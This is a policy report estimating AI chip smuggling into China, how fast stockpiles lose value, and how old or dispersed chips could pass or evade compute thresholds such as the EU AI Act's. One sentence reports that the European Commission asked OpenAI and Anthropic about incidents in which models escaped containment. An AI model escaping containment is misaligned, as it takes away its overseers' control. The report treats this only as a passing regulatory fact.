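Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025 combines two estimates, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips on sale in China. The two should roughly agree, since a smuggled chip normally has to pass through both stages. Each comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

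The diversion method starts from public allegations made about 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of that. Epoch AI then adjusts for allegations that are false or overstated and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

**smuggled compute = alleged compute × share of allegations that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected**

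Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled to China can be roughly reproduced from its central values. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers as having reached China, with a midpoint of 106,000 H100e. Counting half of Megaspeed's missing chips adds 56,000, and the other cases add 30,000, for a total of 192,000. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to about 153,000, and that about 25% of smuggling comes to light, so it divides by 0.25 to get about 610,000. The full simulation has a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

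Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI's text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for this rate, although a note gives 10% to 60%. In the simplified calculation, changing only the detection rate from 80% to 10% raises the result from 190,000 to 1.5 million H100e, which covers nearly the full range.

Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion (also about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%), which is a reasonable but loose analogy. It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. A 25% rate means that undetected smuggling was three times as large as detected smuggling. In the simplified calculation, that is about 460,000 H100e, more than four times the size of Supermicro's alleged scheme. Schemes that large are harder to hide than small ones,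 so a higher rate may be right for them. But prosecutors took more than two years to expose Supermicro's alleged scheme, and others as large could still be running.

The resale method multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells, so it does not need a detection rate. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each generally selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which give a total of about 120,000. Epoch AI also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 146,000. The simulated total tends to be higher because a few very large vendors raise it more than the small ones lower it.

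For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range to 20 to 200 vendors because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for bigger sellers during the H20 ban. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The most uncertain input is sales per vendor, where the top of the range is 59 times the bottom.

Epoch AI then averaged draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion side because its cases include specific quantities. This produced the median of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods have different sources of error. They rely on different kinds of evidence, but Epoch AI notes that both probably count some of the same chips.

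There are two main earlier estimates of how many chips smugglers brought into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one for 2024. In April 2025 Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology policy, extended their work to 2025.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
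| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years, chips | 378,000 (ChinaTalk) | 466,000 |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total in H100e is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from counting more chips and the rest from assuming more powerful ones. Epoch AI estimates that 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67%. It also estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell chips.

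The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than the table suggests. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its vendor numbers from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS estimate would affect all three. The main independent check is Epoch AI's diversion method, which depends on the detection rate. That rate therefore matters more than any other assumption, and better evidence on it would narrow the estimate more than another round of vendor interviews.

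### How rule changes bring stock onto the market

A resale market makes stockpiling more attractive. In the earlier break-even example, a company spent $1,800 to save $6,000 if a ban came, but only on a chip it needed. If it can resell, it could also make $6,000 on a chip it never needed, so its own needs no longer limit how many it should buy. The broker's cut and the risk of US sanctions reduce the profit. But with a price rise like the B300's, from the US price to five times that, the same purchase would be worth making if the buyer thought a cut-off was even 4% likely.

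A new rule can also leave owners with chips they can no longer use as planned. On 16 November 2026, BIS announced limits on Chinese companies' remote access, or renting time on chips located in another country. CNBC then reported that sellers were offering unusually large numbers of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s, according to Stan (2026) in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*.

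Two of CNBC's three sources, including Jack Duhamel, the president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said the surge came directly from the rule. One seller had told GPU Mart the same. The two sources other than Duhamel said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. These accounts are good evidence of why owners wanted to sell, but they describe offers, and it is unclear how many chips have been sold.

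The quantities are modest. If a B300 is counted as roughly equal to a B200, 5,000 of them would be about 12,500 H100e, or 2% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Some of the chips will probably go to lawful buyers. Data centres in Asia were also trying to rent spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices dipped.

The gap between Chinese and US prices is worrying because it rewards smuggling. Ferreira reported that, within a day of the CNBC report, Shenzhen sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, which sells for around $550,000 in the US. At the top asking price, an owner with 1,000 surplus chips, or 125 servers, could in theory make about $350 million more by getting them to Shenzhen than by selling them at the US price. The rule increased the supply of unwanted chips in Southeast Asia and, by closing off rentals, probably increased demand for smuggled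 chips in China.

Chips are also resold to buyers outside China. One Chinese reseller offered Russian buyers B300 servers stored in Malaysia (Amir, 2026, *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*). According to Stan, a Shenzhen vendor said he had sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians. Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which limits new stock there but does not remove the servers already in the region.

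Loosening a rule can also bring stock onto the market. Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, before Beijing discouraged purchases. A dealer who had paid 6 million yuan for an H200 server would face a large loss if Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong, so dealers have good reason to sell at the first sign that Beijing might do so.

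## How fast a stockpile loses its value

A stockpile loses value in three ways, at very different speeds. Some chips break, old chips can end up costing more to run than they earn, and the rest of the world keeps buying newer ones. Breakage probably takes less than a tenth of a stockpile's capacity each year. The rent an H100 could earn on a one-year contract fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, then recovered about half of that by April 2026. At recent growth rates, a stockpile's share of the world's compute halves about every eight months.

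### Chips that break

The claim that a heavily used AI chip lasts three years at most has a weak origin. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to an anonymous Google engineer's guess, probably from an interview with a company that pays industry insiders to answer questions. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes.)

The GPU failure rate that critics of the industry quote most often, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for 54 days and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. Lockwood lists 148 of these as faulty GPUs and 72 as faults in GPU memory. Those 220 faults equal 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. Epoch AI counts 268 GPU-related failures in the same run, or about 11% a year.

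But engineers can often restart an interrupted job on the same machine, so an interruption does not necessarily mean that a chip has died. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and restarting the software resolved 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs, according to *Leto* (2026). Many of the remaining failures needed only a reset or a repair. The same chips also tend to fail repeatedly. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, a study of the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that GPUs with one serious memory error were prone to another.

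Meta has since published a lower rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 214 of the newer job's 678 interruptions, which works out to about 3% of the chips a year. Including every fault in the connections between GPUs and servers would raise this to 5%. Part of the improvement came from quickly removing GPUs that malfunctioned, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the chips became more reliable.

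Newer chips may be less reliable than older ones. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,056 A100s and H100s at the University of Illinois over two and a half years. Serious memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the H100s, but each H100 had 96 gigabytes of memory and each A100 had 40, so the rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher.

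Titan, an older supercomputer also at Oak Ridge, gives a longer record because it ran for nearly seven years, until 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a loss rate of 0.3 a year because Titan's GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. At that rate, only about 16% of the chips would still work after six years, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 Titan GPUs, or 22%. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest part of the machine still worked after three years. Oak Ridge replaced some GPUs, which makes survival harder to measure, but a loss rate near 4% a year fits these counts much better than 30%.

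In the Titan supercomputer, GPUs at the top of each cabinet, where the air was warmest, failed sooner than those at the bottom. A company that hastily installs its reserve in a poorly cooled building should expect more failures.

| Setting | What the figure counts | Approximate yearly rate per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | Interruptions from GPU or memory faults | 9–11% |
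| Meta's later job, about 32,000 GPUs | The same, with and without connection faults | 3–5% |
| Titan, 19,319 GPUs | First serious failure of each GPU | 4% |
| IBM's AI clusters | All hardware failures, many repairable | 24–60% |

The IBM figure comes from *ReviveMoE* (2026), which cites failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. Not all of these failures are permanent, but a company under an export ban may be unable to send a broken chip back to its maker, so some faults that are temporary for an American cloud company would be permanent for a stockpiler. A 9% loss rate is therefore a reasonable cautious estimate for a stockpile, though it is probably too high for chips with normal support.

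Whole machines have also lasted well. Oak Ridge ran Summit and its 27,648 GPUs for almost six years, and extended its life because researchers still found it useful, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to replace most of the GPUs. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Amazon might have swapped in spare GPUs, so this is better evidence that old servers are worth keeping than that their chips never break.

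In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that failures had removed about 7% of the installed capacity of Nvidia chips, or 27% at worst. It assumed an average life of five years, roughly midway between the Titan and Llama 3 figures, and also tested three and nine years. Epoch AI notes that both sources include failures that did not destroy the chip, so chips may last longer than either suggests. Newer evidence also suggests that five years is too short. An average life of five years implies that more than 60% of chips should fail within five and a half years. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in 2020, yet the number of A100s for rent rose by 13% between March and September 2026, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. That count covers only GPUs that cloud companies list for short-term rental, but the increase would be surprising if A100s were failing in large numbers.

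Failures also idle working chips, because one fault can stop an entire training run. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta kept 95–97% of its training time productive with 32,000 GPUs. With 100,000, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute recovery, leaving 44% of the time for training. Their method restarts only the affected group of GPUs and raises that share to 80%. A stockpiler planning one very large run therefore has more to lose from interruptions than from dead chips, though better software can recover much of that loss.

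### Chips that no longer earn their keep

A chip can be worth replacing while it still works. Companies account for this through depreciation, spreading the purchase price over the years they expect to use the chip. A $25,000 H100 depreciates by about $4,200 a year over six years, or $8,300 a year over three. Assuming a longer life therefore raises reported profits in the early years.

In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused large technology companies of stretching their depreciation schedules. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, made a more detailed case in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. SpaceDaily reported that both men put the realistic life of an AI chip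 at two or three years, while Nvidia defended the industry's estimate of four to six.

Kshirsagar's main argument is that a data centre has a fixed power supply, so once new chips do much more work per watt, old ones take up power that the new ones could use more profitably. Owners could sell the old chips, but Kshirsagar doubts that there are enough buyers, because most companies with the power and cooling to run them are also trying to sell theirs. He supports his argument with rental prices. H100s once rented for more than $8 an hour, but by December 2025 they rented for about $2.10, and A100s for $1.35. He concludes that owners were earning little more than their running costs.

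That conclusion was too pessimistic even at December's prices. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling and other equipment. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 11 cents an hour. Space, staff and repairs cost more, but probably not enough to bring the total to $2.10 an hour.

Prices then rose. The table shows SemiAnalysis' price range for one-year H100 contracts, taken from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies in the rental market.

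| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

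In April 2026 an H100 earned almost 80% of what it did three years earlier. The earlier fall was also smaller than Kshirsagar's comparison suggests, because short-term prices swing much more than contract prices. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which combines both, fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, while the one-year contract price fell by 43%. Most rental business is on contracts of six months or longer.

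The rise continued in the short-term market. Renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier, on an index run by the compute-trading platform Ornn (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Prices moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 during that month, so a single day's figure means little.

Scarcity lengthens a chip's economic life because an owner replaces a working chip only when the extra income from a new one covers its price. On the same day in September, the B200 rented for $6.75 an hour on Ornn's index. A B200 draws 1,200 watts, enough to run 1.7 H100s, which would rent for $5.62 an hour. Replacing the H100s with a B200 would earn the owner an extra $1.13 an hour, or about $9,900 a year if the chips were always in use. Epoch AI puts the price of a B200 at about $37,000, so the new chip would take almost four years to pay for itself.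 Selling the old chips would shorten that period, and buying new servers would lengthen it.

Kshirsagar's mechanism still works when old chips are cheap. If H100 rents fell to $2 while B200 rents stayed the same, switching would pay for itself in about 15 months, and owners would hurry to do it. The dispute about chip lifetimes is therefore largely about future supply and demand.

In early 2026 demand for GPU capacity was well ahead of supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before, and a few renewals ran until 2028. Rising memory prices also made new servers more expensive, which led some cloud companies to delay new data centres. SemiAnalysis expected rents to keep rising but said the large number of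 new Nvidia systems arriving during 2026 would test that view.

Ornn reports that short-term rents rose by 20% even for A100s between March and September 2026, and that the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%. One reason may be that older chips are well suited to some newer models. Ornn calculates that running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, costs $0.12 per million output tokens on an A100 at full use, against $0.27 on an H100. The H100 was slightly cheaper for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. These calculations combine tests from different server set-ups, and Ornn has a commercial interest in the rental market.

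Ornn also estimates that a five-year A100 contract costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month contract, compared with 60% for the H100. By the end of the A100 contract, that chip's generation would be more than eleven years old. But these long-term prices are estimates by Ornn's analysts, and nobody is obliged to trade at them.

The argument that chips have short useful lives assumes that their owner can buy better ones. A company under an export ban often can't, so it will keep using old chips long after an American cloud company would have replaced them. The investment research firm Alpine Macro predicted, in a note that Ma summarises, that China's demand would help older chips keep their value. The ban raises the value of a stockpile by blocking access to the newer chips that would otherwise make it obsolete.

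Rising rents also make stockpiling cheaper. Most of the 30% yearly holding cost in the earlier break-even example came from the expected fall in the chip's value. If old chips stop losing value, the example's lower figure of 15%, which covers interest and storage, is more realistic. A company that expects a future glut should still use 30%.

### A shrinking share of the world's compute

The loss that matters most to a company racing others is usually the growth of everybody else's compute. A simple formula combines that growth with breakage:

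**share(t) = S₀e^(−δt) ÷ (W₀gᵗ)**

S₀ is the stockpile's starting capacity and W₀ is the world total at that time, both in H100e. δ is the yearly rate of loss from failures alone, g is the factor by which the world total grows each year, and t is the time in years. The formula assumes that the owner buys no more chips.

At a loss rate of 9% a year, the stockpile keeps e^(−0.18), or about 84%, of its capacity after two years. If the world's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it is 6.25 times as large by then. The stockpile's share of the total therefore falls to 0.84 ÷ 6.25, or about 13%, of its starting value. A reserve that began as 1% of the world's compute would fall to 0.13%.

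Growth may not stay that fast. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate for sales since 2022 was higher, at 3.3-fold a year, so growth has already slowed. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations.

| Yearly growth of the world total | Original share left after 2 years | Original share left after 4 years | Time for the share to halve |
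|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 8% | 0.6% | 6 to 7 months |
| 2.5-fold | 13% | 1.8% | 8 months |
| 2-fold | 21% | 4% | 11 months |
| 1.5-fold | 37% | 14% | 17 months |
| 1.2-fold | 58% | 34% | 31 months |

The bottom rows would apply only if chip sales slowed sharply. If the world total reaches the projected 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, buyers will have added about 30 million of that during the year. If sales then stayed at 30 million a year, the total would still reach 110 million by the end of 2028. A stockpile would keep about 38% of its original share, close to the figure in the row for 1.5-fold growth.

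The failure rate matters little while growth is fast. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a failure rate of 3% a year leaves 15% of the original share after two years, and a rate of 30% leaves 9%. At 1.2-fold growth, the same two rates leave 65% and 38%. Better data on failure rates would therefore be most useful if chip production levelled off.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Volta chips, the generation used in the Summit supercomputer, made up 95% of the computing power of all installed Nvidia data-centre chips in the third quarter of 2020, but 2% by the end of 2024. The total computing power of the installed Volta chips fell by only about a fifth, and that decline came from Epoch AI's assumptions about failures. Volta's share fell almost entirely because newer chips were added.

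China's share would shrink just as quickly if it relied on its existing chips. The 1.75 million H100e it added through 2025 was about 9% of the world total. Without additions, about 1.5 million would be left at the end of 2027, or a little over 1% of a world total of 125 million. To keep a 9% share, China would need about 11 million H100e by then. Huawei is expected to produce less than one million in 2026.

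### Are state-of-the-art chips hard to stockpile?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, holds that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he argues that developing the most advanced AI requires a regular supply of the newest chips. This matters for a treaty he proposes, under which countries could import advanced chips only if international inspectors had certified their AI regulation. The treaty can work only if losing access to new chips hurts a country.

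A stockpile loses its value quickly for a country trying to keep up with the leading developers. To hold its share of world compute for two years from stock alone, a buyer would need to start with 7.5 times the capacity it uses today, or about 20 times for three years. A company using 100,000 H100s would have to buy another 650,000 for the two-year reserve, which would cost about $16 billion at $25,000 each. The leaders' largest sites have grown faster than the world total. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

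A company that stored 100,000 H100e in September 2024 would have matched the largest AI data centre in the world at the time, Colossus 1. After 9% yearly losses, it would have about 82,000 left in November 2026, or 7% of Colossus 2. Future needs are even harder to meet in advance. Belfield expects that the largest training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and tens of millions of H100e, which is at least as much compute as the whole world owned at the end of 2025 and more than any country could quietly stockpile.

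The argument is weaker for a country that only wants to reach a fixed level of capability. After two years, its stockpile can still do 84% as many calculations per second, no matter what anyone else has bought. A training run that took 35 days would take 42, and a developer can wait an extra week. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on its old H800s.

Better software can make an ageing stockpile more capable. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A stockpiler would not get all of that reduction, because some of it comes from newer chips and lower profit margins. But if better software and models made each chip three times as productive every year, the shrunken stockpile would do about 7.5 times as much useful work after two years as it did at the start. Alpine Macro's note estimates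 a smaller gain from software updates alone, which had made the A100 two to three times faster than at its launch five years earlier.

A stockpiler may not need to train its own model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A country with enough old chips to run such models could reach a given level of capability soon after the leaders, as long as developers keep releasing them. But a new model may need more memory than an old chip has, or use a number format that the chip handles badly, and a small stockpile can't serve many users however good the software becomes.

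A stockpile's shrinking share of the world's compute reduces some dangers more than others. Belfield names cyber-weapons and biological weapons among the main worries about advanced AI. In cybersecurity, defenders with far more compute might find and fix software flaws before an attacker with old chips can use them. Having more compute than the attacker helps less against a biological weapon, so a stockpile that can still run a dangerous enough model remains a threat even when it is a tiny fraction of the world total.

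## Effects on compute thresholds

A stockpile's share of the world's compute shrinks quickly, but old chips can still cross a fixed threshold because it does not rise as the world's compute grows.

Governments have set compute thresholds for training runs, individual chips and clusters (groups of linked chips in one place). Each kind works only under certain conditions.

| Threshold | Status in late 2026 | Where the number comes from | Works only if |
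|---|---|---|---|
| Training run: 10²⁵ FLOP, EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | The developer's own estimate | The regulator knows who has enough chips for such a run |
| Training run: 10²⁶ FLOP, US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | The developer's report | As above |
| Training run: 10²⁶ FLOP, California's SB 53 | In force | The developer's own estimate | As above |
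| Chip: TPP of 4,800, US export rules | In force, with case-by-case review for some faster chips | The chip's specifications | Buyers can't make up for slower chips by buying more |
| Cluster: 10²⁰ FLOP per second, Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | The owner's report | One owner keeps the chips together |

The AI Act's threshold has the strongest legal backing. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or will pass it, must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the same category if it is as capable as the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An amendment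 that delayed other parts of the law left that date unchanged, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment; those requests did not concern hidden training runs.

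Regulators depend on developers to report honestly. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has built an independent technical way to check reported training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, suggests asking for two estimates, one based on the chips and one on the model's size and training data. Honest estimates can differ twofold, so the study would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. That margin is as wide as the gap between the EU and Californian thresholds, and a dishonest developer could adjust both estimates to match.

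### How few old chips a training run needs

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the chip-based calculation:

**training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve on average. An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 10,000 of them at 40% utilisation do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. They take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and about 290 days to perform 10²⁶.

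At 40% of peak performance, 2,048 H800s would take 47 days to perform the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek's V3 model. The actual run took a little under two months, so the 40% assumption is slightly optimistic.

A holder who can wait needs far fewer chips. The table shows how many would reach each threshold in one year at 40% utilisation.

| Chip | 10²⁵ FLOP in a year | 10²⁶ FLOP in a year |
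|---|---|---|
| H100 or H800 | 800 | 7,900 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,000 | 10,300 |
| A100 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| H20 | 5,300 | 53,000 |

Eight hundred H100s would cost about $20 million new and draw about 1.1 megawatts with cooling. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s before the 2022 ban. A training run on those chips could pass the EU threshold in three months and 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half years.

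A training run takes longer on an older stockpile because fewer chips remain. After five years of 9% annual losses, a reserve of 10,000 H100s would have about 6,400 left. These would take 45 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 29 for the full reserve, and about 16 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with ten.

Small stockpiles matter most where the threshold is lowest. The revoked US order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and 100 A100s could pass that in three months.

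### Weaker chips in larger numbers

A chip just below the US limit of 4,800 TPP has about 0.3 times the processing power of an H100, so about 33,000 of them can do as much arithmetic as 10,000 H100s. Ansari notes that export controls rely on stopping restricted buyers from combining weaker chips in this way, but provide no means of stopping them.

The limit still makes computing more expensive. At $12,000 each, H20s cost about $80,000 per H100e, compared with about $25,000 for an H100. They also use almost four times as much electricity as H100s for the same arithmetic. The RTX Pro 5500, which Chinese companies have been ordering by the million, costs at least $38,000 per H100e. Splitting work among more chips also adds time spent exchanging results.

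Those costs would deter a start-up more than a large technology company. The H20s that Chinese companies bought before the 2025 ban add up to about 220,000 H100e. If a single owner had all of them in one cluster, it could in theory reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days.

### Splitting a cluster or a customer

Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) whose machines had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A company with 90,000 H100s in one building would not have had to report them, yet it could have exceeded the order's threshold for reporting training runs in about a month. The cluster limit therefore added little protection against a developer who failed to report a run.

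A much lower limit would catch more clusters, and one treaty proposal would register any with more than 16 H100e. But an owner can also divide its chips among several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would draw about 1.4 megawatts apiece, much less than a large data centre, and would be easier to mistake for ordinary industry. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators map clusters using public statements, chipmakers' sales records and satellite images, but this map would probably miss many smuggled or older chips.

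Regulators can also track the total compute a customer rents, wherever the chips are. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $17 million at April 2026 rents. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's hours and raise an alert at set fractions of a threshold. A customer who split the run equally among four companies would reach a quarter of the threshold at each, so the companies would have to share their records. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the EU would also need other governments to cooperate.

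Even a perfect record of rentals would omit a developer that trains on its own chips.

### Training across several sites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips must combine their results after every step, which requires very fast links. DiLoCo, a training method that Google researchers introduced in 2023, lets separate sites train a model together while communicating less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the others its changes. The sites average the changes, update their copies and start again. If they do this every 20 steps, they send about a twentieth as much data.

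Later methods compress the updates as well. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (Nedelkoski, Acker et al., 2025) reports a further reduction in communication of up to 16-fold. When Covenant-72B was trained over the internet in 2026, its updates were compressed 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also found that separate groups of chips can train without waiting for one another, with results comparable to standard training on text and image tasks. In simulations where some chips failed, dividing a training run among 16 groups raised the share of available time spent on useful work from 40% to 86% with 2.4 million chips, and from 88% to 99% with 150,000 chips.

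The real experiments used only thousands of chips, and the simulation assumed one interruption per chip per year, about six times the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run. The gain would be smaller at Meta's rate and larger for a stockpile of old chips that fail often. The owner of such a stockpile has a reason to divide a run even when not trying to avoid regulation.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what a hidden run would cost. It simulates a developer with at most 16 H100e per site, a slow 100 megabit-per-second internet connection and two years to finish. The last column of the table shows how much compute an efficient run in one data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

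| Target | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 112 GH200s | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

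The GH200 is similar to the H100 but has more memory. The targets already account for the work lost when the sites' copies of the model drift apart. The last column also accounts for limited memory, since a small site can't hold a large model and has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient.

Rahman concludes that developers could evade the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds with $31 million and $3.8 billion of hardware, respectively. The calculations support this, but the larger run is less dangerous than it sounds. It would produce a model about as good as one from an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimated training compute of GPT-4, because hiding the run across thousands of tiny sites wastes most of the chips' computing power.

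A stockpiler would need such tiny sites only if a 16-H100e limit were in force. With fewer, larger sites, the losses shrink. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) found that dividing a run adds little to the compute it needs unless there are many sites with limited memory and slow connections. The paper used Rahman's simulator, so it does not independently confirm his results. Nobody knows the exact losses at the largest scale. If the owner of 10,000 H100s divided them among seven sites and lost 40% of their work, as in Rahman's seven-site case, training a model that would have taken 29 days at one site would take 48.

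Old chips can be especially useful under a compute limit because they can provide more memory for the same total speed. Under a limit of 16 H100 equivalents per site, an owner could install 16 H100s with 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, or 50 of the larger-memory A100s with 4,000 gigabytes. Rahman finds that the A100 is often the best choice for this reason and recommends limiting each site's memory as well as its speed.

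Dividing a run among sites does not exempt it from the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, all the compute that goes into a model counts, including compute used to train separate copies that a developer later merges. Multi-site training makes a run harder to find, so its effect on the threshold depends on how well regulators can track chips.

### Compute used outside the count

A developer can also use a stockpile for work that doesn't count towards the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines exclude failed experiments and the compute used to run a finished model. When a developer trains one model on another's outputs (distillation), they also exclude the compute that trained the original model. Running a finished model on 10,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation would use about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of uncounted compute, 13 times the threshold.

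Models can now improve their answers by using more compute when they run, for example by reasoning at length or choosing the best of many attempts. Erben and colleagues warn that a smaller model could reach advanced capabilities this way. A stockpiler with too few chips for a leading training run can therefore still use them to make an existing model more capable.

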